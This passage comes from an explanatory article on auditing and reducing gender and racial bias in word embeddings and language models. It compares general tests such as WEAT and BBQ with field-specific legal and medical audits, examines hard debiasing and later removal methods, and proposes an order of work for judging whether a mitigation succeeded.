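Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women in agentic adverts, because only the difference for women was statistically significant. However, they don't report testing whether it differed from the difference for men. Women scored only 0.13 below men for agentic jobs but 0.42 above them for communal ones, so most of the pattern comes from the models recommending communal jobs such as "Patient Care Coordinator" more strongly to women.

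The language that WEAT measures as closer to male terms is also the language of jobs that the recruiter models recommend relatively less to women. But WEAT didn't identify which part of the advert affected the ratings. Job titles alone gave d values of 1.42 and 1.45, yet the recruiter models showed no significant effect when they were given only the titles. When they were given only the descriptions, women's ratings differed by 0.69 between the two types of advert. A company that used the WEAT scores to decide what to rewrite might have changed the titles and left the descriptions, the main cause, as they were.

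The task also mattered. When the same models played a job seeker and rated their own interest, female personas gave the two types of advert almost the same rating (8.35 and 8.47). The WEAT score would be the same for either task, because it depends only on the text of the adverts and the gender terms. The embedding models also differed from the models that gave the ratings, so the study can't show that the associations caused the behaviour.

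The study's largest effects were for race, for which it had no WEAT comparison. When adverts replaced inclusive language with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", the recruiter ratings fell by 2.20 points for Black candidates and 1.00 for White candidates. White candidates had started lower, at 7.16 compared with 8.45 for Black candidates, so the two groups ended up with almost equal ratings.

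### General and specialised audits of language models

For chat models, the closest equivalent of a general-purpose bias test is a benchmark of everyday questions. One of the best known is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). Many of its 58,492 questions lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might mention an old and a young employee and ask which is bad with computers. The correct answer is "unknown", but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype.

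Few audits compare such a benchmark with a specialised one on the same models. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), an audit of fairness in judicial settings, notes that only a minority of studies test fairness in particular fields. In the most direct comparison, *HALF* (2025), Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues scored eight models on 12 datasets. The table shows BBQ beside a legal test, which asks models to classify cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and a medical test, which varies the patient's gender or ethnicity. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means fairer.

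| Model | BBQ | Legal cases | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Across the eight models, BBQ scores correlate at 0.78 with medical scores and −0.86 with legal scores. The model with the best BBQ score is also the best on medical questions, but it is one of the worst on legal cases.

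These correlations depend heavily on the three small LLaMA models. Without those models, the correlations shrink to 0.35 and −0.27, which mean little with only five models left. The scoring may also explain part of the reversal. The BBQ score includes accuracy, which favours capable models. The legal score may favour weak ones if it rewards small gaps between groups, because a model that classifies everyone's cases badly can have small gaps. The legal test also covers different groups from BBQ, comparing applicants by gender and age, and cases by the state involved. The table is therefore good evidence that a BBQ score can't replace a legal test, but weaker evidence that legal language is the reason.

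Mekky and colleagues also report that the ranking changes when they give more weight to fields where bias does more harm. But the column they label as the unweighted average repeats the BBQ scores, so they are actually comparing BBQ with a weighted average of all 12 datasets. GPT-4.1 drops from second place on BBQ to fifth on the weighted average. Its true unweighted average is 48.6 out of 100, close to its weighted score of 47.6, so the weighting explains little of that drop.

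BBQ can miss bias even in everyday questions. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) examined the probabilities behind models' answers. One model, Jev, nearly always answered "unknown" and so scored close to zero for bias, but the probability it gave to the named people leaned towards the stereotype in all 11 categories. This matters if a developer uses the model in a system that doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer.

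In medicine, a general benchmark may also use the wrong standard of fairness. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) points out that assuming equal rates across groups works poorly for clinical questions, because some conditions are more common in one group. Specialised audits therefore often keep the clinical facts fixed and change only the patient's description. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding demographic details changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. Some of those changes may be medically justified, and others may occur because the model is sensitive to any change in wording. Adding an irrelevant detail of similar length instead, such as the day of the appointment, would show how many answers change even without demographic information.

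Specialised tests don't always agree with one another either. *FairMedQA* (2025) tested five models on patient descriptions rewritten to provoke bias, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest bias rate. On the medical questions in *HALF*, GPT-4.1 came fifth of eight, well behind its smaller version. Both results can be correct, because the studies compared different sets of models on different questions, but two hospitals that each relied on a different study could reach opposite conclusions about GPT-4.1.

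## Judging whether a mitigation worked

Developers who find bias in a set of vectors usually try to remove it and then rerun the test. A lower score is evidence that the mitigation worked only if the test measures the harm in question and doesn't share its words with the mitigation. A method tuned to a general-purpose word list can reduce the score on that list to zero and leave the field's own associations in place. Developers therefore need to choose the measure before they score a mitigation. If they choose it afterwards, they may also unintentionally pick whichever measure improved the most.

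### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced hard debiasing, the best-known mitigation for fixed embeddings, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They developed it on word2vec vectors trained on Google News and assumed that most of the gender information lies along a single direction.

To find that direction, they took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences aren't parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction, g, that accounts for most of the variation among the differences.

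The method then neutralises every word that shouldn't have a gender. It subtracts the word's component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

The last step equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that the two words have opposite components along g and are otherwise identical. A neutralised word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

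Someone has to decide which words are gender-neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 gender-specific words among 26,377 frequent ones, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words and phrases in the vectors, and treated the rest as neutral. They call the choice subjective and say it should ideally fit the application. In law, "testatrix" and "executrix" (a woman who makes a will and a woman who carries one out) should keep their gender, but a list drawn from news might omit them. Equalising can also destroy a legal meaning. They give the example of the verb "grandfather", which means to exempt existing cases from a new rule, a meaning "grandmother" doesn't have.

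Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies from the word vectors and asked crowd workers to judge them. The workers judged 19% of the analogies to reflect a gender stereotype before debiasing and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. The method provably makes each neutral word equally distant from both words in an equalised pair, so the crowd's judgements are better evidence of its success than those distances are.

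The same proof applies to WEAT. If the group words are equalised pairs and the quality words are all neutralised, the two groups have the same average association, and d is zero regardless of how men and women are described in the corpus. If the gender terms serve as the quality words instead, every association is zero and d becomes 0/0. Rounding errors alone may then produce any value between −2 and 2, because d does not depend on the absolute size of the gap. Anyone who runs WEAT on debiased vectors should also print the average cosines.

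### When the field's gender direction differs

Suppose the ten general word pairs give the direction (1, 0), and the difference between male and female litigants in the field's own text has the direction (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. Hard debiasing sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 0.87), so 87% of the length of the field's direction survives. A test along the general direction then returns zero, even though a word whose gender component lay entirely along the field's direction keeps 75% of its projection on that direction, before rescaling.

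The share of the length that remains after debiasing is the sine of the angle, so half remains at 30 degrees and all of it at 90. The angle in this example is invented, but an analyst can measure the real one before debiasing. This involves subtracting the average vector of the field's female group words from the average vector of its male group words, then taking the cosine of the result with g. A cosine of 0.5, ignoring the sign, means 60 degrees.

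A developer who removes the direction that separates European American from African American given names may leave much of the racial difference between surnames in place, and court opinions mostly use surnames.

### What stays recoverable

Even in everyday text, one direction doesn't hold all the gender information. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, which trains new vectors with most of the gender information in the last number, so that users can drop that number. They left out words gendered by definition and looked at the words that had leaned most towards men or women before debiasing.

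| Measure | Original word2vec | Hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words: match between two automatic clusters and gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of a word's original lean with its share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation for occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

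Guessing would give about 50% in the first and last rows, so most of the information was still there. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Gonen and Goldberg also reran three WEAT comparisons, using men's and women's given names as the gender words because both debiasing methods deal well with words like "girl" and "her". After hard debiasing, men's and women's names still differed significantly on careers and family (a reported p of 0), maths and arts (0.00016), and science and arts (0.0467). The last result is marginal, and p-values alone don't show how far the associations fell. Still, a developer who had tested only with pronouns would have concluded that the vectors were unbiased.

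Not all of the recoverable information is prejudice. The most male-leaning words included "rookie" and "training_camp", and sports words would cluster together even if women played as much sport as men. Bolukbasi and colleagues make a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for other reasons. The 92.5% figure therefore overstates how much stereotype is left. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program trained on biased hiring decisions could use such clusters to favour men even if its input contained no pronouns. Whether that happens depends on the program, so their measures show that harm is possible but do not measure how much would result.

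Later methods remove more. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish male-leaning from female-leaning words, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated the process on what was left for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural classifiers during removal to target traces that a linear classifier can't detect.

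The ranking of these methods depends on the measure. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do and disturbs the other words less. The 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores, so a developer who relied on WEAT would choose them, while one who cared most about leaving other meanings intact would choose the single projection.

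*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that removes all linear information about a group. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, it does this by making the groups' average vectors equal. This guarantees that a linear classifier trained to recognise the groups does no better than chance on the data used to fit the formula, so its failure there is not evidence that the information is missing from new data. In their tests on chest X-rays, the method removed the overall difference between patients with and without a chest tube, but the tube's presence remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

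Names could behave the same way. Suppose two groups have 100 names each, and both groups have an average cosine of 0.09 with "granted" after debiasing. In the first group, 80 names come mainly from criminal cases and average 0.08, while 20 come mainly from civil cases and average 0.13. In the second group, 20 names come mainly from criminal cases and average 0.05, while 80 come mainly from civil cases and average 0.10. The overall test shows no difference, yet the first group's average is 0.03 higher in both kinds of case. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender might be hidden in a whole dataset but recoverable among nurses alone. They therefore trained each round's classifier on a single profession. Another method, from He and colleagues, adapts LEACE to equalise the averages within each label.

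### Debiasing legislation

*Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, by Nurullah Sevim, Furkan Şahinuç and Aykut Koç, reports the fullest test of hard debiasing on legal vectors. They started with Law2Vec, a public set of vectors trained on 123,066 documents, most of them British and European legislation. Its corpus wasn't available as a single collection, so they gathered 327,248 documents themselves. They trained one set of vectors, Law2VecNew, on the whole collection, and separate sets on texts from the UK, the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan. They left out court decisions, which describe real events and so reflect who commits crimes. They argue that legislation should be neutral between the sexes.

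They wanted at least one measure designed for law, so they compiled a list of 57 words related to crime. Each word's projection is its cosine with the direction from "he" to "she", so a negative value leans male and a positive one leans female. Their score, CriBias, averages the sizes of the projections and ignores their signs:

CriBias = 100 × (sum of |projection| over the listed words) / (number of listed words)

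Law2Vec had the highest score, 11.168, followed by the Canadian and Japanese vectors. All but one of the crime words leaned male in Law2Vec, "burglary" most strongly (−0.228). In the vectors that Sevim and colleagues trained themselves, the words leaned both ways. In UK legislation, for example, "damage" leaned male (−0.125) and "harassment" leaned female (0.181). They suggest that US Supreme Court decisions in the Law2Vec corpus explain the contrast. Those decisions account for only 68 of the corpus's files, though some may be very long, and the two sets of vectors also differ in other ways.

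CriBias also has weaknesses. It ignores signs, so a corpus that links every crime word with men can score the same as one that links half with men and half with women. As with the clinical vectors, part of any score is noise that depends on the vectors' length. Randomly oriented vectors of 300 numbers would score about 4.6, and vectors of 100 numbers about 8.0. The word list also includes any word with at least one criminal use, such as "damage", "death", "custody", "drug" and "enforce". In legislation, those words often concern insurance, pensions, children and medicines.

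After hard debiasing, the projections of the crime words fell to around 10⁻⁸, which would bring CriBias down from 11.168 to a few millionths, a value small enough to be rounding error. Both the general projection measure and the crime-specific one therefore showed no remaining bias, but this agreement is weak evidence that the mitigation worked. The crime-specific measure uses new quality words but keeps the general gender direction, which is exactly what hard debiasing removes. Any list of neutralised words would have given the same result, whatever their subject.

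Three other measures didn't depend on that direction alone. Two, taken from Gonen and Goldberg, were clustering the 1,000 most gendered words and comparing each word's lean with its neighbours'. The third used a model trained on each set of vectors to predict the strength of anger, fear, joy and sadness in a text. It compared each model's average predictions for men and women on template sentences that differed only in the person, such as "The conversation with my mother was…". The last two columns of the table average the published gaps for the four emotions, ignoring their signs.

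| Vectors | Clusters matching gender, before | After | Emotion gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law2Vec | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Law2VecNew | 100% | 99.8% | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| UK | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| EU | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Canada | 100% | 100% | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Australia | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The clusters barely changed. The neighbour measure improved slightly for Law2VecNew, Australia and the EU, and hardly at all for the others. Sevim and colleagues call their results mixed and conclude that hard debiasing addresses only one of the ways vectors can carry bias. Japan is missing from the table because its small corpus lacked most of the word pairs the method needs.

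The measures also give conflicting results about where debiasing worked. The emotion gap vanished for Law2Vec and Canada, where the clusters didn't change. It grew slightly for Australia, where the clusters improved most, and for Law2VecNew. These gaps are tiny compared with the predictions, which mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7. The published results give no range over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.01 could come from the randomness of training. But the choice of which country's vectors to release would still depend on which measure was used.

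Sevim and colleagues also checked that the vectors were still useful. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on stayed at 0.95 for five of the six sets and fell from 0.98 to 0.95 for Law2Vec. They then averaged the vectors of all the words in each European Court of Human Rights case and trained classifiers to predict whether the court had found a violation, one for each of nine articles of the human rights convention. Across the 54 combinations of article and vectors, accuracy rose by an average of 0.1 percentage points. The largest drop was for discrimination cases with the Canadian vectors, where accuracy fell from 79.55% to 72.72%, a difference of three of the 44 test cases.

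This is good evidence that debiasing did no general damage. It doesn't show that the predictions became fairer, because overall accuracy can stay the same while the errors fall on different people. The evaluation needed to compare errors for male and female applicants before and after debiasing, but it didn't. Removing one direction out of 300 may also barely change an average over every word in a judgment, so the classifiers may have kept using whatever gender information they used before.

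### Dropping older opinions

A simpler mitigation is to train only on recent text. US court opinions go back centuries, and a developer might hope the bias comes from the oldest ones. Matthews and colleagues tested this by retraining their vectors on seven shorter periods, all ending in 2020. The longest began in 1865, after the Civil War, and the shortest in 2000.

Leaving out older opinions did not remove the bias. Even with opinions from 2000 to 2020 only, African American and Hispanic surnames had moderate to large disadvantages compared with European ones, on both the legal words for tone and the words for outcomes of motions. As the older opinions were dropped, the scores for tone improved slightly, while those for motions stayed about the same. Someone who tested only the tone words would have seen modest progress and missed the lack of change on motions.

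The mitigation may even have increased bias against Asian and Pacific Islander surnames. Their tone scores also improved slightly, but their disadvantage on motions was strongest in the vectors trained on the most recent opinions.

The gender results depended on the words used to represent men and women. Scores stayed fairly stable for terms such as "he" and "woman", but scores for given names swung between favouring men and favouring women. This may partly reflect names that changed gender over the decades. The link between men and careers persisted in every period, with both the original and expanded word lists.

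The slight improvement in tone may not be real. Matthews and colleagues built the legal lists from the whole corpus, so the words may suit recent opinions less well, and poorly fitting words tend to shrink d. Rebuilding the lists from opinions since 2000 would test this.

They conclude that a field needs adapted tests to evaluate any mitigation. Their results fit that view, but they don't report running the everyday pleasantness lists on the shorter periods, so we can't tell whether the cut-off would have looked more effective on the general-purpose test. They did run the original lists for careers and families, and those results led to the same conclusion about the cut-off as the adapted test.

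Their split by area of law shows another way to misjudge a mitigation. With the gender terms, the tone lists gave a score close to zero for the whole corpus (0.089), but showed strong bias in two of the seven areas, crimes and property. Motions showed the opposite pattern, with clear bias in every area except crimes. A developer who debiased the vectors and checked only the overall tone score would have seen almost no room for improvement, and could have missed bias getting worse in property cases.

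Scores for individual areas need cautious reading because the test uses only ten gender terms a side. Shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.46, so at least one of seven areas would reach 0.8 in either direction by chance nearly half the time. The results for motions are harder to dismiss as chance, because the bias recurs in six areas. The choice of names also changed the size and direction of the scores for some areas, though judges' names consistently gave larger scores on motions than the original given names did.

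### An order of work

These failures suggest an order in which to do things. The example is a tool that extracts the outcomes of motions from court opinions.

1. Fix the harm of concern. Here, it is that the tool misses more of the successful motions made by people with Hispanic surnames than of those made by people with European ones. The developer should also decide at this point how small the gap has to become, since any reduction can look like success once the work is done.

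2. Choose a measure of that harm, here a test on motions, and check on the unaltered vectors that it can tell frequent winners from frequent losers. If it can't, a lower score after the mitigation will mean nothing.

3. Set aside word lists that the mitigation will never use. With 200 surnames in each group, the developer can keep 100 from each for the final test and do the same with the outcome words. The reserved words should also include an independently compiled list.

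4. Apply the mitigation, using only the remaining words. It helps to make a second copy of the vectors and remove the same number of random directions from it. If the scores fall as much in that copy, the method has achieved nothing specific to the groups.

5. Retest on the lists set aside, overall and within each area of law, and print the average cosines beside d. Then test the tool itself by swapping surnames in sentences that report successful motions, and compare its accuracy for each group before and after.

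The two checks in the last step may disagree, because embedding scores often fail to predict what a system does. If the WEAT score falls but the tool still misses more motions from Hispanic parties, the mitigation has failed. If the tool no longer misses more of their motions but the names still cluster by group, the developer can reasonably release this tool, but shouldn't pass the vectors on to another team as debiased.

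The reserved lists also become less reliable as a test the more they are used to choose between mitigations. A developer who tries ten mitigations and keeps the one that scores best on those lists has tuned the choice to them, and needs new names and words for the final test.
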